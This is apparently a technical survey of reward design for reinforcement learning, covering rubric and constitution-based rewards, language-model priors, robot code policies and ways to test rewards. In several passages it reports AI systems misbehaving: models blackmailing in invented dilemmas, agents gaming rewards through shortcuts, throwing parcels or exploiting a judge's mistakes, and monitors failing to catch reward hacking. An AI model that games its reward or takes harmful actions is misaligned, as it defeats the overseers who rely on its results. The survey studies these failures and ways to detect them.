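The overall score was much more useful for ranking finished answers than for training. Adding it to the rubric raised the result on a standard ranking test from 77.0 to 84.7, but in training it added only 0.6 points. The code checks added 2.1, mostly on tests of the kind of explicit limit they check. An overall score could plausibly make up for gaps in a rubric, since it can penalise padding that no criterion mentions. But Weng and colleagues didn't test their reward on medical advice, where the gaps did the most damage.

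### How AI companies use written specifications

AI companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items. They used 89 of the items in their experiments and estimated each item's starting weight from a language model's rankings of answers. They then changed some of the weights, picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and fine-tuned smaller models on those answers.

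Changing the weights had the intended effects, including on topics absent from training. More weight on conservative arguments made answers more conservative but had little effect on how harmful they were. More weight on fulfilling requests made answers more helpful but also more harmful, so separate weights make that trade-off visible but do not remove it.

Some rubric items, such as flattery, can't be judged from a single answer. The judge compares the model's answer with its answer to the same question without the user's opinion, and checks whether the substance changes. Penalising such changes made models much less sensitive to users' opinions.

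Companies give less detail about their rewards. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes using a constitution to generate written policies on contentious issues, which then serve as rubric items. According to The Decoder, OpenAI researchers added a small amount of reinforcement learning on desired traits, such as truthfulness and fairness, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks.

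OpenAI's main document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that no single method teaches all of it. The paper also lists reasons models still depart from the Spec: training can lag behind new versions, accidentally reward the wrong behaviour, miss rare situations, or produce the right answers for unintended reasons.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) uses 596 prompts to measure how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, received the whole Model Spec and a short rubric for each prompt. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The prompts were simple, everyday requests, so these figures don't measure resistance to deliberate manipulation.

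Guo and Wolfe found that the short rubrics made grading more accurate, even though the judge already had the full document. To check each rubric, they wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and compared the labels with the judge's verdicts. Anyone who writes a training rubric can run the same check before using it as a reward.

Much of the companies' training on these documents doesn't use them as rewards. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching models the text of safety specifications and training them to reason about it before answering. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution to write training documents, conversations and model answers, and to rank possible responses. The company replaced its earlier list of separate principles with explanations because it expects a model that knows the reasons for a rule to handle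 new situations better.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* tested whether models would take harmful actions, such as blackmail, in invented dilemmas. Training on examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of harmful actions from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the reasoning behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3%.

Models that started reinforcement learning with better behaviour kept their lead throughout. But the rewards in that test favoured harmlessness, as did the earlier training. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that models can still learn to break the written rules when the later reward conflicts with them.

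## Starting from a policy that already leans towards the instruction

With a policy prior, the instruction influences which actions the agent tries as well as how they are scored, so the agent doesn't have to start by moving at random.

### How tightly to hold the policy to the prior

Many methods train the agent on the ordinary reward but charge it for departing from the prior. The agent maximises

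expected return − λ × KL(π ‖ p)

Here π is the agent's policy, p is the prior, and λ sets how heavily the agent is penalised for departing from the prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(a) log(π(a)/p(a)) over all actions. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the agent favours actions that the prior makes unlikely. In a longer task, the penalty applies at every step.

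For a single decision in which action a has value Q(a), the best policy has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/p(a)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose the prior gives probability 0.9 to an action worth 0 and 0.1 to an action worth 1. With λ = 0.5, the better action has weight 0.1 × e² = 0.74 against 0.9 for the worse one, so its probability is 45%. The last column shows the better action's probability when the prior gives it only 0.001.

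| λ | Better action, prior 0.1 | Better action, prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96% |

This prior is wrong, and with λ = 0.5 the agent takes the worse action more often than not, even if it knows both values exactly. More training won't help, because the penalty has changed which policy is best, which potential-based shaping never does. The two actions are equally likely when λ equals the gap in value divided by the logarithm of the prior's odds, here 1/ln 9, or about 0.46. If the prior gives an action zero probability, the agent will never take it, whatever the value of λ.

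Researchers often start with a high λ and lower it during training. The right values depend on the size of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving λ.

### A language model's action probabilities

Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used this method to train agents that people could cooperate with. They first tested it on a simple game. Alice can see which of five balls are worth +1 and which −1, but Bob can't. Alice says a number, and Bob either takes a ball or ends the game. After Bob takes a ball, its value becomes −1.

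Many private codes between the players earn the maximum score, and ordinary Q-learning settled on codes that a human partner would struggle to guess. Hu and Sadigh gave Bob the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to assign a probability to each reply. In all ten training runs, Bob learned to take the ball that Alice named. He also learned to stop when she repeated a number. He learned this from the reward, because the instruction doesn't mention stopping and GPT-J couldn't identify when he should stop.

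They then trained agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. A pair can agree that a colour hint means "play this card", or that a rank hint does. GPT-3.5 classified each action as fitting the instruction or not, and actions that fitted were given e (about 2.7) times the probability p(a) of those that didn't. The agent picked the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log p(a). λ started at 0.15, so fitting the instruction initially gave an action an advantage of only 0.15 points in a game with a maximum score of 25. This was enough to settle close choices between conventions. The agents scored 23.8 and 23.9 when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 24.0 for agents without an instruction.

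Ten people also played with the agents. They averaged 18.7 points when they had read the agent's instruction, 7.8 when they hadn't, and 9.8 with an ordinary agent. So the benefit depended on telling the human partner about the convention as well as training the agent to follow it. The method also tolerated some mistakes in the prior, since randomly reversing 10–15% of the language model's answers made no noticeable difference.

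#### Fewer samples from better proposals

All the Hanabi agents started from a policy that already played competently, so that experiment doesn't show how much training a prior saves. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*. Their language model proposes five actions, and a learned value function chooses among them, giving higher-valued actions a higher probability. They prove that this procedure approaches the formula above as the number of proposals grows.

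In a text version of the cooking game Overcooked, the agent had to learn from recorded steps how to serve a salad. CQL, a standard algorithm for learning from recordings, failed with 12,000 steps and succeeded with 24,000. With the language model's proposals, about 1,000 steps were enough. However, CQL is a weak baseline here, because imitating the recordings earned an average reward of 0.91 with 4,000 steps, compared with 0.32 for CQL.

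The number of proposals matters because the agent can't choose an action that the language model doesn't propose. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks with up to 50 possible actions, one proposal per step gave a score of 0.19, five gave 0.80 and ten gave 0.81. On tasks not seen in training, the scores were 0.04, 0.46 and 0.50.

#### When a fixed prior becomes a limit

*PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model's action probabilities with an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of its environment. In one text adventure, the agent kept walking north into a closet and coming back. The language model gave most of its probability to going west, which broke the loop.

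A fixed language model helped early in training, but performance later levelled off too low. Training it from the beginning was even worse on the long game Zork, where performance collapsed because the planner's early value estimates were mostly noise. The full system first trains the planner alone, then alternates 2,000 planner updates with 200 language-model updates. On 18 grid-world tasks, it ended with an average return of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the planner without a language model.

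The advantage of a prior can also disappear as real data accumulate. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) found that, in a digital health application, samples generated by a language model were useful when no real ones existed. Once there were 40 to 200 real samples per action, they clearly worked better than any number of generated ones. Fewer environment steps also don't always mean less time. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a small network does the exploring because it takes steps orders of magnitude faster than a language model.

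### Filtering proposals by what the robot can do

A language model may propose a sensible action that the robot can't carry out yet. SayCan, a 2022 system, multiplied the language model's score for each skill by a learned estimate of the skill's chance of success in the current situation. Suppose the parcel robot is in the corridor, and the language model scores "pick up the parcel" at 0.6 and "go to the mail room" at 0.3. Their estimated chances of success are 0.05 and 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot goes to the mail room first.

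SayCan carried out 74% of its long tasks successfully, but it needed skills that engineers had already trained and couldn't improve them.

### Programs as policies

A language model can also write the policy itself as a program. Code as Policies, a system from 2023, turned an instruction into Python code that called ready-made functions for perception and movement. This approach has no λ because the policy changes only when someone or something rewrites the program.

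The ready-made functions contain much of the necessary knowledge. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models on seven simulated robot tasks. Success fell as they replaced functions for whole movements with basic ones, such as a solver that finds the joint angles for a given hand position. With the basic functions, no model's first attempt matched programs written by human experts, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. Most models improved when they could read error messages and printed values, then write more code. Adding camera images worsened results, but adding a written description of what had changed in the images improved them.

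#### Rewriting the program after each failure

In Kumar (2026), *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, a coding agent revises the robot's program between attempts:

1. The robot runs the current program for one episode, without any help from the language model.
2. Software records the reward, the phases the robot went through and images from key moments.
3. The coding agent, Claude Code, identifies the main failure and its likely cause, then writes a new program.
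4. Software checks that the new program runs and limits the size of each movement. If the check fails, the robot keeps its last working program.

The first program for lifting a cube did not get past the reaching stage. Claude Code found an error of 2.5 centimetres in the depth estimate and corrected it. In the next episode the gripper pushed down while closing, so Claude Code changed the program to hold the gripper still as it closed. The third episode succeeded, as did four repeats from random starting positions. A second task, putting a can in a bin, succeeded in the third episode and then in all 20 repeats.

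Stacking one cube on another took 20 versions and reached a 91% success rate. In the remaining failures, the gripper knocked the lower cube while placing the upper one. Claude Code identified this problem but didn't find a way to avoid it.

The method first succeeded within 1,500 environment steps for the cube and 3,000 for the can. The reward search by Lee and colleagues used a billion steps for one tabletop task because it trained a new policy for every candidate reward. The tasks differ, and some in the reward search, such as plugging in a charger, are harder. The figures of 1,500 and 3,000 also exclude the repeated tests that produced the 91% for stacking. Even so, a physical robot taking ten actions a second could complete 3,000 steps in five minutes. Kumar tested the method only in simulation and expects reward search to perform better where large-scale training is possible.

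Rewriting still requires a definition of success, because the coding agent reads the episode's reward, and it depends on being able to start again after each failure. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on hard simulated tasks in November. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 77% of 391 tasks with full information about the simulator and unlimited resets, but only 30% of the same tasks with just the robot's sensors and usually no resets. Resets helped it more than knowing the exact positions of objects.

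Some agents in these tests chose to train a policy instead of writing one. In a soccer task, only trained policies won. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026) describes systems such as RHO and MEMENTO, which use evolutionary search to improve policy programs.

### Pretrained robot policies

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. It has already learned from many recorded demonstrations, so it can serve as a prior for movements that are hard to describe in words.

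Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, kept such a model fixed and trained a small network to adjust its proposed movements. Training includes a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the network's movement and the proposal. This is the same as a KL penalty if both are treated as normal distributions with the same fixed spread. Removing the penalty hurt performance more than removing any other part of the system. The researchers hid the proposal in some training examples to keep the network from copying it.

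After 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice per task, the robot's success rate at driving a screw rose from 20% to 65%. Half of the trained robot's attempts to plug in an Ethernet cable were faster than every human demonstration. The penalty did not stop it from learning to press and wiggle the connector, a useful movement that no demonstration showed. But the reward depended only on success or failure, so it would not have discouraged a movement that slowly wore out the socket.

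In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) further trained a pretrained model on eight physical tasks, such as flipping a toy egg and striking a pool ball into a pocket. After an average of 19.1 minutes of practice per task, it succeeded in all 30 test attempts on each. The table compares training with and without help from existing behaviour.

| Study | With the prior | Without it |
|---|---|---|
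| Yan and colleagues, salad task | About 1,000 recorded steps were enough | 12,000 steps were too few |
| *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* | 1 million steps | 2 million steps for the same success in unfamiliar situations |
| Dong and colleagues, four of the eight tasks | 30 of 30 after 14–18 minutes | 5.5 of 30 on average with the same training budget |

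The second row compares two runs from *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Both fine-tune a pretrained model, but only one also trains on recorded behaviour, so the comparison measures the value of adding recorded behaviour rather than the value of pretraining.

These figures don't include the experience used to build the prior. Xu and colleagues collected 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations for each task, often more than the practice that followed. Dong and colleagues used demonstrations to bring weak policies to about 40% success before reinforcement learning began, and a person corrected the robot during practice. The method without a pretrained model also used human corrections, but it learned everything else from the robot's own attempts. With more practice, it succeeded 27 times out of 30 at picking up a cube and 13 times out of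 30 at the pool shot.

### Unstated conventions and hidden reward errors

Neither the parcel instruction nor a reward for delivery forbids throwing the parcel. A language model that has read about offices would give throwing a low probability, so the prior can supply a convention that the specification leaves out, but it can also supply a wrong one. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) found wrong conventions in a related use, where a language model writes a model of the environment. Further interaction introduced a wrong convention in three runs that had started with an exact model, and only one of them recovered.

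A good prior can also hide a bad reward. Suppose carrying the parcel to the desk takes 40 steps and throwing it there takes 20. With γ = 0.99, the return is 0.67 for carrying and 0.82 for throwing, so the reward favours throwing by 0.15, but the prior gives throwing a probability of 0.001. The table applies Hu and Sadigh's Hanabi schedule, which halves λ at each stage, to this choice.

| Stage | λ | Probability of throwing |
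|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.0375 | 5% |
| 4 | 0.0188 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.0094 | over 99.9% |

A designer who tested the robot in the first two stages would probably conclude that the reward was fine. When throwing becomes the main behaviour, the average return rises, which looks like progress. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which a reward tracks the true objective well under the starting policy but stops doing so once training optimises it, leaving the agent worse than when it started.

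Keeping λ high would prevent the throwing, but it would equally suppress a legitimate shortcut that is just as unlikely under the prior. The formula contains only probabilities and values, neither of which shows whether the reward is wrong or the prior has a gap. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a strong penalty limits the agent to roughly the quality of its starting policy, while a weak one lets it exploit errors in the reward.

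A prior gives no protection between options it makes equally likely. If the corridor and the lab are equally likely routes under the prior, the reward alone determines which one the policy takes. Protection can also be weaker than it seems when the prior imitates a trusted person. That person might never throw a parcel, but a model trained on a limited number of deliveries still assigns throwing some probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proves that staying close to such an imitation doesn't guarantee staying close to the person.

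Penalising actions has another weakness, because one unusual action can have large consequences. An agent that always throws the parcel at one step and otherwise follows the prior incurs a penalty of λ × ln 1,000, or about 7λ, no matter what the parcel hits. *Correlated Proxies* therefore penalises differences from the starting policy in how often the agent visits each state. In its experiments, this kept the agent from exploiting the reward while letting it improve on the starting policy. For the parcel robot, the states would have to record the parcel's condition.

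## Testing whether the reward matches the requirement

The parcel-throwing robot behaved well early in training even though its reward favoured throwing, so a few good episodes don't show that a reward is right. A designer needs several tests, and the ones that take the fewest resources come before any training.

| When | Test | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Score hand-made good and bad runs | Wrong formulas and badly chosen weights | Misbehaviour nobody thought of |
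| Before training | Search the reward machine for profitable loops | Bonuses worth more than finishing | Faults in the labels or the environment |
| Before training | Compare the reward's ranking of runs with a person's | Disagreements about which run is better | Risks outside the sample |
| During training | Track a separate measure of success | Reward hacking | Faults that both measures share |
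| After training | Review behaviour with a new evaluator | Success by the wrong means | Rare faults |
| After training | Change the environment | Rewards that work only in familiar settings | Changes nobody tried |

### Hand-made runs

The designer writes down a dozen or so runs, marks each as acceptable or unacceptable, and calculates its return. Every acceptable run should have a higher return than every unacceptable one. The unacceptable runs should include ones where the agent does nothing, does things in the wrong order, or reaches the goal by a forbidden route.

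For the parcel machine, one bad run is {}, {parcel}, {}, {desk}, in which the robot drops the parcel on the way. With γ = 0.9, this run earns a return of 0.729, the same as a correct delivery in four steps. The test exposes the gap in the formula. A vacuity check would miss this gap, and a user could overlook it in a back-translation.

The test runs need realistic lengths because discounting can change which run scores higher. Suppose a hand-written reward gives 1 for delivery and deducts 0.1 for entering the lab, with γ = 0.99. If both test runs take four steps, the one through the lab scores about 0.1 less, and the reward looks right. In the real building, the corridor takes 40 steps and the lab shortcut takes 20. The corridor run then returns 0.67 and the shortcut returns 0.82 − 0.09 = 0.73, so training would favour the shortcut.

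### Loops that pay repeatedly

To find loops, the designer can treat the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent may choose any transition, and calculate the best strategy. If the machine gives a bonus at every step for carrying the parcel, the calculation shows whether carrying it forever yields more reward than delivering it. This check would also have flagged the score in CoastRunners, the boat-racing game.

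A loop with a positive reward can be harmless. Camacho and colleagues compute potentials that reward the parcel robot for waiting, but these potentials raise every return by the same amount, so delivering is still better.

Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues automate a related check in *MOVEMO*. They describe a reward for a simulated racing car as six automata with 21 states in total. A model checker then tests whether stated properties hold for every combination of inputs and shows a counterexample if a property fails. One property is that the speed reward must be negative if the car is more than 10 km/h too slow on a straight. The checks helped them find and fix mistakes in their reward.

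The properties can contain mistakes too. As printed, another property applies only when the speed error is below 10 and the car is more than 10 km/h below its target speed. If "speed error" means the gap to the target, these conditions can't both hold, so any reward satisfies the property.

Both properties also concern the reward at a single moment, whereas the agent maximises total reward over time. Booth and colleagues' study included a reward that would make an agent drink forever. That reward ranked the best and worst situations correctly, so it would pass a check of this kind.

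### Comparing rankings with a person's

People can often say which of two imperfect runs is better, even when they can't put a number on either. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such judgements to calculate a trajectory alignment coefficient. (A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a run.) The formula is

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

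P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Their example is a self-driving car with three possible trajectories, plus a policy that mixes two of them:

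| Case | Average return | Reward's ranking | Person's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe trip 90% of the time, crash 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The four cases form six pairs. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five pairs and differs on whether the risky policy is better than staying parked. There are no ties, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

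A sparse reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for anything else does worse. It misranks the risky policy in the same way, and it also gives crashing and staying parked the same value. The coefficient is then (4 − 1)/√(6 × 5), or 0.55.

Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if all the runs start from the same state, because it shifts their returns by the same amount. A designer can therefore test a reward with or without its shaping terms.

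A perfect coefficient applies only to the cases in the sample. Raising the crash penalty from 50 to 100 lowers the risky policy's average to −1, which puts all six pairs in the right order. But the reward still ranks driving above parking at any crash rate up to 9%.

The coefficient can also be high when the reward has a serious error. Twelve runs form 66 pairs, so one disagreement gives a coefficient of 0.97. If that disagreement puts a lab shortcut above the best proper delivery, the agent will still be trained to take the shortcut. The designer should check the pairs near the top of the ranking as well as the coefficient.

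#### What the user studies found

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners, using the grid world with food and water from Booth and colleagues' study. Participants saw a ranking of 12 runs and repeatedly chose between two rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they also saw a plot of the rankings. They also reported a lower mental workload.

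The conditions were favourable because participants didn't have to produce the ranking, which came from the task's true score. They also chose between finished rewards instead of writing their own.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, adjusting eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The 20% has a standard error of 20 points, which implies that one of the five wrote a reward that worked nearly every time and the other four wrote rewards that almost never did. The coefficient helped, but the task was still hard. The simulator's own reward reached 100%, and participants who saw the coefficient still changed the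 weights 44 times on average.

It also needs enough comparisons. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) used it to discard weak rewards before training agents for a racing game. It needed about 100 comparisons to predict which of two rewards would produce the better driver, but the system collected at most 40 per search. In the much simpler grid world, coefficients from 12 runs agreed closely with those from 1,200.

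A system can also learn reward weights by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient, as Muslimani, Du and colleagues did. The designer then needs new comparisons for testing, because the reward was fitted to the old ones.

### During training

The designer should record a second measure of success that the agent isn't trained on. For the parcel robot, the reward might use labels from camera images, while the simulator's internal state supplies a count of correct deliveries and lab entries. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses a simple version of this check with multiple-choice questions, some of which include a hint. On those questions, the training reward is 1 for the hinted answer, while the true reward is always 1 for the correct answer, so the two rewards diverge if the model learns to follow wrong hints.

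An agent's reward may rise without a rise in success because the agent is collecting legitimate partial rewards on the way to its first success, so this pattern is not always reward hacking. The designer can calculate the maximum return from partial rewards in advance. If the only partial reward is a single bonus of 0.2 for picking up the parcel, an average return above 0.2 with no correct deliveries means that something is wrong.

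The second measure should not come from the judge that supplies the reward, since the agent may be exploiting that judge's mistakes, as Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model did. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the same problem arising without any training. When one model repeatedly revises its work to get a better score from another, the score can keep rising while the quality of the work falls.

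Without a separate measure, hacking is harder to spot. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested detectors on six training runs with known hacking start times. Monitors with a fixed procedure raised no alarm in three of the runs, and giving them the training score didn't improve their accuracy. Claude Code, a general coding agent, often detected the hacking but didn't reliably identify when it started.

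Another option is to plant a loophole whose use software can detect with certainty, as *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does in text games. In the parcel robot's simulator, the loophole could be a button that falsely registers a delivery. Counting the presses shows whether the agent exploits it, but not whether the reward has other loopholes.

### After training

A success rate doesn't show how the agent succeeded, as with the humanoid that leaned on its package. In the Gran Turismo experiments, some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. Ma and colleagues therefore also measured how long each car touched other cars or left the track, and disqualified any agent that did worse on either measure than the worst of five agents trained with Sony's expert-designed reward.

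All ten agents from the full system passed. In that system, a person commented on the best driver after each round and a language model revised the reward. When a language model also wrote the comments, only three of ten agents passed. The two measures were not part of the search, so they could reveal faults that the language model's feedback had not corrected. But they cover only two kinds of bad driving, and a car could still block others unfairly without touching them.

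When an evaluator finds bad behaviour, the designer needs to know whether the reward or the training caused it. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests editing the recorded run as little as possible to remove the fault, then comparing the two returns. For the thrown parcel, the original run has a return of 0.82 and the corrected one 0.67, so the reward encourages throwing and more training won't help. If the corrected run had the higher return, the agent wouldn't have learned the task well enough yet.

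Test runs can easily miss rare faults. A robot that enters the lab on 3% of its runs has a 5% chance of completing 100 test runs without entering it. For a fault that occurs on 0.1% of runs, the designer needs about 3,000 test runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

The last step is to change the environment, especially in ways the reward doesn't cover, such as a wet floor, a heavier parcel or a second door to the lab. In Booth and colleagues' study, moving the food and water to opposite corners was enough to expose many of the faulty rewards.

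### What human designers got wrong

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can work well with one learning algorithm but fail with another. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for their grid world and ranked the rewards by how much of the time the agents were not hungry. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated (correlation 0.07). With one reward, agents were not hungry for about 24% of all training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, but only 3% when it was 0.99.

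Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that kept a DDQN agent fed for 14% of its training steps and submitted one that kept it fed for only 0.1%. The discarded reward may have done worse with the algorithm the participant was using, which is how this kind of overfitting arises. A designer can check for such overfitting by repeating the final training with a second algorithm and discount factor.

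*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* found more dangerous faults in published work. Of 19 publications on self-driving, 13 clearly used shaping rewards, such as a bonus for staying near the centre of the lane. The researchers studied eight of these closely, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping changed the best policy.

The researchers then compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards they could evaluate, one of which was for a racing game, seven gave the crash a higher return. They also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked earned a higher return. Even under the strictest reward, that rate was 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

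If a safe trip earns 10, the crash penalty must be about 10 million to rule out more than one crash per million trips. A designer might defend a smaller penalty because a beginner crashes often, and a large penalty would teach it never to move. The researchers reply that the true reward shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest starting from a better policy, or training with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

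Their procedure has eight checks, including these comparisons and searches for loopholes and missing requirements. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says the checks are hard to apply by hand in a domain as complex as driving, and found no comprehensive automatic alternative.

### Do language models repeat these mistakes?

They repeat at least some of these faults. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* points out that Text2Reward and Eureka use dense rewards without the potential-based form, so a bad LLM output can change which policy is best. This is the first fault on the driving researchers' list. The reward flooding that Wang and colleagues found is an example of the damage it can do.

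Language models also have trouble with weights. In the Gran Turismo experiments, GPT-4o generated rewards that differed considerably from one another. After Ma and colleagues adjusted only the weights to match the best generated reward, the average correlation with it was close to 1. The model had therefore chosen much the same components each time and mainly varied their weights. Newer models may do better, but most of Booth and colleagues' participants, who also had to set only the weights, failed.

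Rewards may also overfit to one training algorithm, because systems like Eureka usually select them by training every candidate with the same algorithm. These systems also rely on trial and error, as human designers do. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that the language model typically receives only the results of training and has to infer which incentive caused a failure. The paper's system gives the model direct measurements of which actions the reward favours.

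### Treating the reward as evidence

All these tests depend on somebody imagining the right situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in the environment the designer had in mind.

In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training environment contains only dirt, grass and targets, so the reward doesn't cover lava. Later, the robot encounters lava on the shortest route.

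The method considers many possible true rewards and assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in training)

The expected true return measures how well the behaviour produced by the written reward scores under a possible true reward in the training environment. The number β is higher for a designer who makes fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

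Suppose each step deducts 1 from the reward, the route through the lava takes 5 steps and the route around it takes 9. A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava, because −5 is better than −9. But training contained no lava, so a reward that also deducts 10 for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the written reward is no evidence against such a penalty. With the penalty, crossing scores −15 and going around still scores −9, so a robot that plans for the worst plausible reward goes around.

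Planning for the average would not be enough. If the robot gives the lava penalty a 10% probability, crossing averages −6 and still looks better than going around.

In simulated grid worlds, robots that used this method entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. This was true even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. They did worse when the designer's reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target.

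#### Objections and later work

The method can make a robot too cautious. A reward that adds 10 for the unfamiliar terrain fits the training data just as well, but a robot that plans for the worst case ignores that possibility, so it would avoid the terrain even if it were valuable. The robot's behavior also depends on the choice of baseline. If the designer sets the value of waiting to 0 under every possible reward, the robot waits unless some other action is better under all of them.

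Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can observe. If no such sum penalises lava, the robot can't infer that it should stay away. The calculation requires solving many planning problems, which is slow in complex environments.

Booth and colleagues' findings partly support the method, since many of their participants' rewards failed only in the harder layouts. But many of the errors came from the same misunderstanding of how rewards add up, which the method doesn't account for because it models errors as random.

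Later work lets the agent ask the designer questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer compares possible rewards, and the system picks the comparisons that reveal the most about the true reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) repeats this as the agent encounters new groups of environments, and the agent plans cautiously in the meantime. A robot that encounters lava can then learn from the designer whether to avoid it, instead of avoiding everything unfamiliar.

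### Verifying the trained policy

If the designer has a formula and a model of the environment, software can check a policy without relying on a sample of runs. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens in the product MDP, and the software can calculate the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose that at every step a robot in the corridor has a 5% chance of completing the delivery and a 0.1% chance of slipping into the lab, and otherwise stays in the corridor. Its success probability x satisfies

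x = 0.05 + 0.949x

so x is 0.05/0.051, or about 98%. Unlike an estimate from test runs, this result has no sampling error, but it is only as accurate as the model.

Large neural networks and continuous movements make exact calculation harder. Qian and Mitsch's *Reward Shaping from Hybrid Systems Models in Reinforcement Learning* lists several alternatives. Some tools try to prove that the network and the system it controls stay within safe limits. Others search for a run that breaks the rule, and others block unsafe actions while the agent operates.

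A proof about the specification doesn't carry over to a policy trained on it. Qian and Mitsch adapted a formally verified model of train control and derived a speed penalty from it for a simulated car. Some of the trained agents still broke the speed limit when the next limit was lower than the current one.

Whether a check tests the intended requirement also depends on how the formula is linked to the environment. In one version, the formula's symbol for the next speed limit referred to the next limit on the road, so the car should slow down before reaching it. In another, the symbol referred by design to the current limit, which encouraged the car to meet each limit by the end of its zone instead of the beginning. Two of the three kinds of agent trained this way satisfied the resulting safety check, which worked correctly but no longer tested the ordinary rule about speed limits.

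DeepMind (2020) attributes the exploitation of loopholes to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. Verification can't detect that kind of fault because it takes the formula as given, so only someone who knows what the instruction meant can find it. If a robot always dropped the parcel on the way to the desk, a verifier using the original parcel formula would correctly report a success probability of 100%, even though the parcel never arrived.
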